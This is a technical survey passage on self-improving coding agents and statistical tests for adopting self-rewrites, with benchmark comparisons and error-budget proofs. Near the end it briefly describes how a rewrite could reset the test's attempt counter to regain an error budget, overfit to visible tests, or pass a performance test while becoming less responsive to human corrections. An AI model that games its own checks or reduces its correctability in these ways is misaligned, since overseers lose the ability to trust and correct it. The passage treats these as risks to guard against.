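*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) collects the published scores of the simpler versions. The Polyglot figures here are for a subset of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Greedy choice of parents | 39.7% | 30% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| No archive | 23% | 14% |

Without an archive, each working child replaces its parent whatever its score, so the system doesn't select for performance. A greedy rule, which keeps only immediate improvements, selects too strictly. On the way to the best SWE-bench agent, two children scored lower than their parents, at rounds 4 and 56. The greedy rule would have rejected both and lost the better agents that followed.

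This differs from executing or discarding a rewrite in several ways. The parent stays in the archive, so a bad child wastes some computing time but doesn't ruin the only agent. The search must choose which agent to develop next. The tests are also repeatable, and they measure how well a child solves coding tasks instead of how much reward it will earn over the rest of its lifetime.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a better coding score is also better at improving itself, because editing one's own program is a coding task. SICA, a similar system described in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), relies on this assumption even more heavily. In SICA, the best agent so far makes the next edit, and agents are ranked by a combination of test score and the time and money spent per task.

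### Judging a program by its descendants

An agent that solves many tasks may still produce poor successors. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. It pools the clade's test results so far to estimate the expected score of the best agent the clade will contain when the search ends.

Suppose agent A has solved 6 of 10 tasks, and its children have solved 9 of 30 between them. Agent B has solved 4 of 10, and its children have solved 18 of 30. The Darwin machine gives A the higher score, 60% against 40%. The Huxley machine scores each agent's clade, which here includes the agent and its children. A's clade has solved 15 of 40, or 37.5%, and B's has solved 22 of 40, or 55%. Because the Huxley machine uses Thompson sampling, it will usually develop B but sometimes A.

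The aim is to find the best descendant, but pooling can hide it in an average. If one agent in a clade solves 9 of 10 tasks and nine others solve 2 of 10 each, the clade's rate is only 27%. To reduce this problem, the Huxley machine gives more tests to agents that are doing well. If the strong agent takes another 90 tests and passes 81, the clade's rate rises to 57%. This works only if the search identifies the strong agent and keeps testing it.

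Wang and colleagues tested how closely each system's measure correlated with the highest score later found among an agent's descendants. They gave more weight to estimates based on more tests. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin machine's measure, 0.44 for SICA's and 0.78 for the pooled estimate. On Polyglot, the figures were 0.38, 0.27 and 0.63. They excluded the branch containing the best descendant so that the pooled estimate would not already include the score it was meant to predict.

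They then gave all three systems the same starting agent and up to 800 task evaluations.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The saving in computing time is large, but the lead on SWE-bench is two tasks, 34 against 32. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the Huxley machine improved an agent from 53.2% to 61.4%. On a related set of tasks that the search had never used, the improved agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the initial agent. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, solved 39.6% with the same language model.

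Wang and colleagues also prove that anyone who knew the true value of every clade could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score counts, that tests are repeatable, that each self-modification uses one unit of a fixed budget and that proofs use no resources. These assumptions remove much of what makes the original decision difficult. In the earlier example with 100 steps left, executing rewrite A while the search continued was better than discarding it only because A earned more during the ten-step wait. If only the final program counted, the two options would tie. The practical system also differs from the theorem because it uses estimated values instead of true ones.

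We can test more directly whether a rewrite produced a better improver by giving the old and new versions the same starting program and comparing the programs they produce. This is close to executing and discarding the same rewrite in parallel. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) reviews such tests. In the Self-Taught Optimizer, the improved version was better with GPT-4 but not with two weaker language models. In AIDE², a discovered agent ended at 0.780 and a human-designed one at 0.782, with three runs each, and the researchers called the result inconclusive. Better products are therefore not enough to show that a system has become better at improving itself.

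### Scoring an edit before it runs

The Darwin and Huxley machines can evaluate a child only by running it. A Gödel machine uses proofs to evaluate a rewrite before running it, and in October 2026 two groups tried to do the same with statistical forecasts.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) first made 96 edits to an agent's program and tested each edited agent four times on 16 tasks. They used the results to fit a linear formula that predicts an edited agent's solve rate from the solve rate before the edit and eight numbers taken from a language model's representation of the edit's text. In each of the next 24 steps, the system generated eight edits and ran only the one with the highest predicted solve rate.

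They compared this method with a version that used only the parent's solve rate, and with the Huxley machine's rule for choosing parents. All three used the same number of task evaluations. The forecasting method used about two thirds or more of its evaluations on the first 96 edits, so it could run only 24 further children, while the Huxley rule could run 144 or 176. The table gives average scores over twelve runs on tasks not used in the search.

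| Method | GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o, Polyglot | Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 81.2% | 22.0% | 82.3% | 57.4% |
| Parent's rate only | 84.2% | 23.0% | 85.3% | 60.4% |
| Huxley rule | 85.1% | 25.7% | 86.5% | 64.0% |
| Forecast from the edit | 87.0% | 28.4% | 86.6% | 65.2% |

On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, the forecasts with GPT-4o beat the parent's rate alone by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.7 to 5.0). They beat the Huxley rule by 1.9 points, but the interval was −0.9 to 4.7, so this lead may be due to chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two were level.

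The forecasts were weak. Their rank correlation with the measured solve rates was between 0.18 and 0.34, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. A weak forecast can still help when the system can run only one of eight edits. But the formula predicts only the edited agent's score and doesn't account for later rewrites. The system also runs the edit with the highest forecast even if the formula predicts that the edited agent will do worse than its parent. That would be a serious flaw if the rewrite permanently replaced the parent, but here the parent remains available.

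*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) uses predictions to guide the agent while it prepares an edit. The predictor keeps learning from the results of earlier edits. Each new agent attempted ten tasks, and those that solved at least four went on to a full evaluation. Predictions raised the median solve rate on these tasks to 29.5%, from 17% with an existing system, HyperAgents. The share of agents that reached full evaluation rose from 5% to 45%.

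Some of that 12.5-point gain may come from revising the draft. When both systems revised every draft once, the rates were 36.5% with predictions and 29.25% without, a gap of about 7 points.

### Accepting edits without scoring them

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that improves an agent without comparing task scores. In each generation, a language model studies the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements. ELITE implements each one in a separate copy of the agent. The model then reads the working versions, decides which changes fit together, and builds one new agent that combines them.

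The new agent replaces its parent if it passes fixed checks, such as whether its code compiles, its tools respond and its main routine runs. The checks don't measure how many tasks the agent can solve.

The next table gives results with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Darwin and Huxley machines used the SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search, and none of the systems used the other two benchmarks for this purpose. The last two rows are variants of ELITE. One tests the seven children on 30 of the Pro tasks and keeps the best, and the other has no fixed checks.

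| System | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE, best child by score | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| ELITE without checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

On the Pro tasks, ELITE finished less than two tasks behind the Huxley machine and took 4.9 hours, compared with the Huxley machine's 15.7. It did better on the other two benchmarks. With a second language model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE again transferred better but fell further behind on Pro. It scored 45.6%, compared with 50.0% for the Darwin machine and 48.3% for the Huxley machine.

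Choosing by score therefore helped most on the benchmark used to compute the scores. Part of that lead may be spurious, because the agents were selected and evaluated on the same tasks. Also, the variant that chose the best child ran only once, while the full system's figures are averages of three runs.

Comparing scores helped little here because most of the edits were good. Ren and colleagues measured the seven children of one generation afterwards. Six had improved from 60% to between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the seventh had fallen to 3.3%. Choosing the best of the six instead of another would have added at most 6.6 points. Similarly, the robot that already assigned a 90% probability to its office being quiet had little to gain from a test.

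Without simple checks, the final agents were worse on average than the one they started from. Even with the checks, some harmful changes were accepted. In one run, two of the five accepted updates lowered the score on the Pro tasks, although the agent still ended at 86.7%. An agent that used this method in a single life would perform worse after such an update until a later one repaired the damage.

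### Whether failures direct the edits

In the Darwin machine, an edit usually begins with a task that the parent failed. Rong He used the public records of the machine's runs to test whether scores show that the edit fixes that failure. Because the machine picks the failed task at random, one can compare how often a child solves that task with how often it solves the other tasks its parent failed.

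Across 145 edits, the children solved the chosen task 12 times (8.3%), when about 16.4 would be expected by chance. They solved the parent's other failures 11.6% of the time. The difference could be due to chance, but a large benefit from seeing the failure is unlikely, because the test had an 89% chance of detecting an eight-point increase in the repair rate.

The edits also barely improved scores on average. On SWE-bench, a typical edit fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. The mean change in score was +1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2. In simulations where edits had no effect on average but varied about as much as the real ones, the best agent reached a median score of 51%, close to the real machine's 50%. Without the archive, the simulation reached 24% and the real machine about 23%.

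Choosing among random variations is therefore enough to explain the Darwin machine's progress, although the simulation can't rule out other explanations and took its settings from the same runs it was meant to reproduce. If this explanation is right, comparing scores produced most of that progress, whereas in ELITE it was almost unnecessary. ELITE used newer language models and a different way of producing edits, so the value of comparing scores probably depends on how good the proposed edits already are.

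The records also give little support to the assumption that better coding agents make better edits, since the effect of an edit did not grow with the parent's score. But agents that edited themselves produced a working child more often, in 49% of attempts on SWE-bench, compared with 33% when the first agent made every edit. Self-editing may have helped mainly by giving the search more working agents to choose from.

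In a simpler, controlled experiment by He, feedback helped direct a model's edits but usually didn't improve its overall score. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, revised its own instructions after seeing one question it had answered wrongly and the correct answer. The revised instructions fixed that question in 14 of 27 cases (52%), compared with 27% for the other failures. Yet only 4 of the 27 revisions raised the overall score, and the average score fell by 19 points. Many revisions had damaged a line about the length and format of answers, so the model ran out of space or answered in the wrong form. An agent that checked only whether its rewrite had fixed the original failure would have accepted many harmful changes.

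The result was better when the instructions contained errors that He had planted, such as a rule to round every arithmetic answer to the nearest ten. One such rule causes many failures, so correcting it helps with many questions. Of the 28 revisions, 21 raised the score, and the average change across all 28 was a gain of 5.4 points.

A second study prevented the model from changing the formatting line and measured the results on new questions. Showing Qwen3-4B the failure itself, instead of a similar one, raised the chance of fixing it by 20 points. For another small model, Phi-4-mini, the increase was 7 points and could have been random variation. The study also had Qwen3-4B make eight revisions in a row, keeping each one only if the score on a separate set of questions did not fall. Accuracy on new questions rose by 13 to 15 points with the planted rounding rule, but by only about half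 a point without a planted rule, because the test could reject harmful revisions but the model rarely proposed useful ones.

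## Statistical guarantees before a rewrite is adopted

A candidate can outscore the incumbent by luck, and the highest scorer among many candidates is usually one of the luckier ones. Suppose the incumbent solves 50% of tasks, and an agent tests 20 rewrites that leave this rate unchanged. If each candidate attempts 100 tasks, its score will typically be off by about five percentage points, and the highest of the 20 scores will average about 59%. An agent that adopts the highest scorer will appear to improve by about nine points, though its true success rate is still 50%.

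This selection bias remains even when the candidates' true solve rates differ. If those rates also vary by about five points around 50%, luck accounts for half of the variation in scores. A candidate that scores 64% then has a true rate of about 57% on average. Testing the chosen candidate again on new tasks removes the bias, because its luck in the first test doesn't carry over.

The risk of adopting a worthless rewrite also grows with the number of worthless candidates tested. If each has a 5% chance of passing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 candidates it is over 99%. A self-improving agent may test hundreds of candidates, so a low error rate per test doesn't make a false adoption unlikely.

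### High-confidence policy improvement

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a method that returns a new policy only if a high-confidence lower bound on its expected reward meets a minimum. The user chooses this minimum, such as the current policy's expected reward, and an error level δ. The probability that the method returns a policy whose expected reward is below the minimum is at most δ. If the candidate fails the test, the method returns "no solution found" and the old policy stays in use.

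The method doesn't have to run the new policy, because it reweights records of the old one. Suppose a robot makes one decision per episode, with a low battery. It recharges in 20% of episodes, which then score 0.9 on average, and searches in the other 80%, which score 0.4. A proposed policy would recharge 80% of the time. Recharging is four times as likely under the new policy, so each recharging episode gets a weight of 4. Searching is a quarter as likely, so each searching episode gets a weight of ¼. The weighted average is

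0.2 × 4 × 0.9 + 0.8 × ¼ × 0.4 = 0.8

which is what the new policy would earn.

This method works only if the old policy sometimes takes the actions that the new one would take. If the robot never recharged, its records would contain no evidence about recharging, and the method would underestimate any policy that recharges. A deterministic program therefore produces no useful records about the new actions a rewrite would introduce. The agent must also know how likely it was to choose each recorded action, and the environment must not change between episodes. Long episodes make the estimate less reliable because the weights multiply. If the new policy makes each of ten actions four times as likely, the episode's weight is about a million, and the estimate may depend on a handful of rare episodes.

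To avoid selection bias, Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the episodes to choose one candidate and the rest to test it. If they tested two policies on the same data, each with an error level of δ, the chance of wrongly approving at least one could be as high as 2δ. When episodes are scarce, the search still tends to pick a policy that looks excellent on the episodes used to choose it but then fails the test. Restricting the search to policies close to the old one makes this less likely.

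In Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must build up momentum to climb a hill, the strictest version of the method found improvements with 900 episodes, or 400 with the restricted search. A version with a less rigorous bound could find them with as few as 50. The method wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases, below the 5% that the researchers allowed.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* also applied its method repeatedly, replacing the policy whenever a new one passed the test. The paper gave 2δ as the limit on the chance of any error in k rounds, but Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. With a per-round limit δ of 0.05, the corrected limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and so guarantees nothing. The experiments also kept the minimum reward needed to pass at an estimate of the initial policy's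 reward, so a later policy could pass while being worse than the one it replaced.

Later methods can test several candidates on the same data by adjusting for the choice among them. *SNPL* (2025) adds random noise to the selection, so that the choice depends less on chance patterns in the data, and then corrects the lower limits. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses lower limits that hold for all candidates at once, and keeps the old policy if no candidate has a positive lower limit on its gain. This guarantee is approximate and becomes exact only as the amount of data grows.

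### One error budget for a lifetime

The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues limits the chance of a false adoption over the machine's whole series of rewrites. Let U be a program's expected score on a specified distribution of tasks, with scores between 0 and 1. The true gain from attempt k is

μₖ = U(candidate) − U(incumbent)

and the null hypothesis is that μₖ is zero or negative. A candidate that is exactly as good as the incumbent should therefore fail, as it would under Schmidhuber's strict inequality.

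The machine may use any earlier results to choose a candidate. Before drawing fresh tasks, it fixes the candidate, the incumbent and the scoring rule, and reserves an error level αₖ for the attempt. It then runs both programs on each fresh task, and the difference between their scores is one paired observation. Pairing prevents either program from gaining an advantage by receiving easier tasks. The machine adopts the candidate if the pairs justify rejecting the null hypothesis at level αₖ, and otherwise keeps the incumbent.

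The levels αₖ must sum to at most a total budget δ. One choice is αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)]. With a budget of 0.05, the first attempt gets 0.025, the second about 0.0083 and the tenth about 0.00045. Each attempt uses up its share even if it fails, but the total never exceeds 0.05, however many attempts there are.

Theorem 1 of the paper is that the probability of ever making a false adoption is at most δ. For the proof, consider the moment just before attempt k:

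1. If the candidate is truly better, adopting it can't be a false adoption.
2. If it isn't better, the test passes it with probability at most αₖ.
3. Attempt k therefore leads to a false adoption with probability at most αₖ.
4. The probability of at least one false adoption is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is at most δ.

The attempts don't have to be independent. The machine can use earlier failures to choose later candidates, provided that each new test is valid given everything that came before.

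A machine that checks the results after every pair and stops as soon as they look good has many chances to be misled by luck. Wu and colleagues avoid this with a test that resembles betting. The machine starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets a fraction of it, for example half, on the candidate in each pair. If the candidate succeeds and the incumbent fails, the money grows by half. If the reverse happens, the money halves, and a tie leaves it unchanged. When the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the money doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the machine can adopt the candidate once it has at least 20 units, which would happen after eight wins in a row.

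The guarantee holds only if rewrites can't change the test, its data or the record of the budget. A rewrite that reset the attempt counter to 1 would give the machine a new budget even if the test stayed the same. Keeping these parts fixed also avoids the problem of trusting a changed proof verifier, but it has the same drawback, since the machine can never improve the procedure it uses to judge its improvements.

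### The number of tests

A test must also be likely to pass good candidates, since a machine that rejects everything never makes a false adoption. For a simple test with a fixed number of pairs, n, Wu and colleagues show that the chance of missing a true gain of μ is at most β if

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

With α at 0.05 and β at 0.1 (90% power), detecting a gain of 0.1 takes about 2,100 pairs. Detecting a gain of 0.02 takes about 53,000, because dividing the gain by 5 multiplies the number of pairs by 25. A stricter α adds far fewer pairs. At 0.00045, the level for the tenth attempt, detecting a gain of 0.1 takes about 3,700.

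The Darwin Gödel Machine's leading agents attempted 200 tasks each. With 200 pairs and an error level of 0.05, a candidate would pass this simple test only if its measured gain exceeded 17 percentage points, and few single edits improve an agent that much.

Other tests can need far fewer pairs. Suppose two programs give the same result on 96% of tasks, the candidate alone succeeds on 3%, and the incumbent alone succeeds on 1%. A test that counts only the disagreements would detect this gain of 0.02 with roughly 1,000 pairs. Such tests suit small edits, which leave most results unchanged.

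Even so, a machine that works this way may eventually stop improving. Wu and colleagues prove that if there is a fixed limit on how strong the evidence from each attempt can be, and the error levels add up to a finite budget, the expected number of adoptions is finite. The machine therefore stops adopting rewrites at some point, even if it keeps proposing good ones forever. The proof gives no useful estimate of when this happens, and a machine that collects more evidence at later attempts can avoid stopping.

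### What the extra testing achieved

In the first experiment, the program estimated the areas under 36 curves by dividing each into intervals, and a rewrite changed the number of intervals. The score was the share of areas estimated within a set tolerance. Each run had 40 proposals, and every candidate first went through a screening test of eight pairs. Wu and colleagues compared three rules. One adopted every candidate that passed the screening, and two stricter rules tested those candidates again on up to 1,024 pairs. They made 2,000 runs for each combination of rule and tolerance.

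| Tolerance | Rule | Runs with a false adoption | Final score | Pairs per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 0.001 | Second test, 5% error each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | Second test, shared budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| 0.0001 | Screening only | 0% | 61.0% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | Second test, 5% error each time | 0% | 61.0% | 859 |
| 0.0001 | Second test, shared budget | 0% | 61.0% | 1,021 |

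With the looser tolerance, the shared budget prevented false adoptions but required about nine times as many evaluations. The final score rose by only about two points, even though every run with a false adoption included at least one harmful change, presumably because later rewrites repaired most of the damage. With the tighter tolerance, the extra testing had no benefit. In both cases, all the benefit came from the second test, since sharing the budget only increased the number of evaluations it needed.

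In a simulation with random gains and losses, the shared budget did reduce the share of runs with a false adoption, from between 3.4% and 4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the false adoptions it prevented were of candidates exactly as good as the incumbent. With the shared budget, the machine also missed useful rewrites. When the largest possible gain per rewrite was 0.1, its total improvement was about a quarter of what it achieved with separate 5% tests.

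Part of that loss came from a weak test. The machine always bet a fifth of its money, which tends to shrink the money when the true gain is below about 0.1. The limit of 512 pairs also contributed. At the tenth attempt, the test detected a gain of 0.1 only 4.6% of the time, but no valid test with the same limits could have detected it more than 14.6% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also ran a short test with a real learning system, a neural network that sorts photographs into 100 ImageNet categories. After initial training, they trained three copies further at different learning rates, picked the one that did best on development images, and compared it with its parent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool. They then repeated the procedure once, starting from the network then in use.

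| Attempt | Gain on development images | Gain in the confirmation test | Only candidate right / only parent right | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.69 points | +11.95 points | 3,941 / 954 | Adopt |
| 2 | +0.43 points | −0.02 points | 401 / 405 | Keep parent |

The second candidate's small gain disappeared on the new images, as selection bias would produce. On a final set of 12,804 images not used in training or selection, the candidate beat its parent by 0.04 points, so rejecting it lost almost nothing. Each confirmation test took about half a minute, compared with roughly four hours for all the training. Testing a coding agent could take much longer, because it may need minutes for each task.

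These tests certified particular trained networks, not the learning rates that produced them. Showing that a new learning rule is better in general requires running the old and new rules from fresh random starts, and each pair of runs counts as one observation. In earlier experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, 30 such pairs had an average gain of 2.2 percentage points, but the lower limit on the true gain was −66 percentage points. Rewrites that change how the agent learns are therefore the hardest to certify, although they matter most for self-improvement.

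### Cheaper and looser tests

The lifetime guarantee is most valuable when one wrongly adopted rewrite can ruin the agent. If the old version remains available, a designer may prefer to accept occasional errors. *PACE* (2026) applies a betting test to each candidate at a fixed error level but doesn't limit the chance of an error over the whole run. A variant that corrected for repeated testing required so much evidence that it sometimes never adopted the real improvement.

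*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BranchCert, a method that needs fewer evaluations but keeps the guarantee. BranchCert decides on a whole batch of candidates using a fixed set of tasks. Every candidate is compared with the same incumbent, so the incumbent attempts each task only once. The method takes the tasks in random order without repeats, so its uncertainty shrinks to zero as it nears the end of the set. It can also use earlier rounds to predict results, then test how far off the predictions are. Poor predictions make the test longer but no less reliable.

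In six series of rounds in which the language model Qwen 3.5-9B rewrote its own instructions, BranchCert used an average of 19.4% of the possible evaluations to reach a decision and made no wrong decisions. Its guarantee covers only scores on the fixed set of tasks, so a candidate that does well only on those tasks can pass without violating the guarantee.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, adapts the Statistical Gödel Machine's test to rewrites that may change the tasks an agent receives. The test finds a lower limit on the average gain that stays valid whenever testing stops, then subtracts ε × W. Here W measures how far apart the old and new versions' scores are, and ε is an upper limit on how strongly the environment reacts to the agent. If the lower limit is 0.05, W is 0.1 and ε is 0.2, the corrected limit is 0.03.

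The correction depends on an accurate value of ε, which someone has to know in advance. Sengupta does not prove that the whole loop is safe and accepts that the test may reject every rewrite indefinitely. The test can also allow small losses. If the tolerance is 0.01 per rewrite, 20 rewrites could pass and together lower the score by 0.2. The complete system raised the number of solved problems from 24 to 28 out of 52 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. Sengupta left this test out of those runs because it took too long, so the gains are not evidence that the test works.

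### Gains on failed tasks and losses on solved ones

Agents often write a rewrite in response to a failure, so the rewrite may fix that failure and break something that worked. Cai and colleagues split the change in expected reward accordingly. Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate. Then

change in expected reward = Z × (average change on failed tasks) + (1 − Z) × (average change on solved tasks)

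Suppose the incumbent fails 30% of the time. A rewrite that raises the average reward by 0.4 on the failed tasks and lowers it by 0.1 on the others brings 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.05. (An agent may solve the same task on one run and fail it on another, in which case the task counts partly on each side.)

Call the first part of the sum L, and let δ now be a limit on the average size of the change on solved tasks. In the worst case, all of that change is a loss. Adoption is therefore certain to raise expected reward if

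L > (1 − Z) × δ

With Z at 0.3 and δ at 0.1, L has to exceed 0.07. The agent can only estimate these quantities, so the paper's first validation rule requires the estimated L to cover both the largest allowed loss and all the estimation errors combined. The gains this rule guarantees add up over a series of adoptions.

The rule rejects every rewrite once the agent is good enough. Suppose reward is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one, the agent fails 10% of the time, δ is 0.1 and the estimation errors total 0.02. To pass, a rewrite must contribute more than 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.11 on failed tasks, but even a perfect successor, which fixes every failure, would contribute only 0.10. More generally, the rule can't approve any rewrite once the agent's expected reward reaches 1 − (1 − Z)δ minus the estimation errors, which is 0.89 here.

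This ceiling comes from assuming the largest allowed loss for every candidate. Cai and colleagues' second rule instead uses each candidate's losses measured on solved tasks, plus a margin for error. A perfect successor has no such losses, so it can pass once the agent has collected enough data to make the margin small.

The amount of data needed still grows as the agent approaches the maximum expected reward. If the agent is u below that maximum, no rewrite can gain more than u, so the test has to detect smaller gains as u shrinks. Cai and colleagues prove that for any reliable test there are cases in which the expected number of candidate runs is at least Z/(10u). For a fixed Z, reducing u from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies this minimum by ten. The data needed by their own rule grows roughly as 1/u², so the same reduction multiplies it by about a hundred.

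They looked for signs of such limits on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems. A language model generated 288 outputs meant to improve an agent's program, 96 with each of three methods. On separate tasks, between 26% and 39% of the outputs from each method appeared to meet the targets for improvement and for small changes on solved tasks. Yet the validation rule, using 48 tasks, approved only two of the 288. These percentages are uncertain, but extra runs confirmed that at least one rejected candidate improved the agent by at least 0.055 on those tasks. In the original validation, its estimated contribution on failed tasks was 0.146, well above the target of 0.05, but the lower limit was 0.038, so there was not enough evidence to approve it.

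### Higher scores and a lost ability to learn

A rewrite can pass a test of present performance and still make the agent worse at learning. Wang and colleagues' limits result, which they illustrated with an ever more flexible polynomial, shows when this happens. They measure flexibility by the largest number of points that a learner could label in every possible way, which is 10 for a polynomial of degree 9.

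To preserve a guarantee of learning, the fixed limit has to cover the whole set of predictors the agent could reach. Limiting each version separately isn't enough. Suppose an agent can rewrite itself only into programs that each give a fixed list of answers. None of these programs is flexible, but an agent that can choose among all of them can match any data.

The theorem in which rewriting destroys the ability to learn also assumes that the agent's utility function rewards flexibility itself. Without that reward, the agent would have no reason to keep rewriting itself once it fits its data perfectly, though it may already be too flexible for the amount of data it has. Wang and colleagues see the same risk in a coding agent that keeps editing until the visible tests pass. Each edit seems justified, but together the edits may let the agent reach so many programs that passing the tests becomes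 weak evidence that a program works.

Their remedy combines a required improvement on test data with a fixed limit on flexibility, and it handles repeated testing differently from an error budget. If the designer fixes the limit before seeing the test data, one can find a margin ε such that, with high probability, the measured error rate of every predictor within the limit is within ε of its true error rate. Suppose a rewrite must lower the measured error rate by at least 2ε + τ. Even if the test understates the new version's error rate by ε and overstates the old one's by ε, the true error rate falls by at least τ. Because ε holds for all the predictors at once, the agent can reuse the same test data for any number of rewrites. However, the margin is large from the start. With a flexibility limit of 50 and 10,000 test examples, ε is on the order of 0.07, so a rewrite would have to lower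 the measured error rate by about 15 percentage points.

An agent can also lose the ability to learn by becoming too simple. Suppose it must learn a cut-off, such as "answer yes to every number from 73 upwards", where the cut-off could be any whole number. A rewrite that limits the agent to 1,000 memory states may save computing time and give the right answers for the present cut-off. But the agent can then represent at most 1,000 rules, so it can never learn some cut-offs.

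A rewrite that raises the agent's score but makes the agent less responsive to human corrections would still pass a test of task performance. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* therefore proposes also testing how strongly the agent responds to a batch of corrections.

### Effects outside the test

The tests in this section compare how two programs perform now, while Schmidhuber's inequality compares expected rewards that include the effects of all later rewrites. In the earlier example with 100 steps left, a statistical test with enough data would approve the version of rewrite A that ended the search, although discarding it had the higher expected reward. The test would reject rewrite C, which only made the search faster, because the measured gain would be zero. More data wouldn't correct either mistake, because the test doesn't measure the effects of later rewrites.

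Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover comparisons of whole futures. Cai and colleagues construct a case in which a first rewrite succeeds and actually raises expected reward, but the new agent has no chance of generating another rewrite that meets the target.

A designer could include the search in the test by letting the old and new versions improve themselves for a while and then comparing the results. Each pair of searches would count as one observation. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took two weeks. If each search took that long, the 2,100 pairs needed to detect a gain of 0.1 would take about 160 years to run one search at a time.

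The guarantees also apply only to the kinds of tasks in the test. Suppose a rewrite has a certified gain of 0.03, but 5% of the tasks in actual use are of a kind the test didn't include, and the rewrite lowers the average reward on those tasks from 0.8 to 0. The overall change is 0.95 × 0.03 − 0.05 × 0.8, a loss of about 0.01.

The length of the test tasks matters for the same reason. A program that works for 917 steps and then stops would pass any test with shorter tasks. A certified gain in average reward also doesn't rule out a rare disaster. Suppose a rewrite adds 0.03 to the score of every task but has a one-in-a-million chance per task of destroying the agent. It would almost certainly pass a test of 53,000 pairs, but an agent that adopted it would have a 63% chance of being destroyed within a million tasks.
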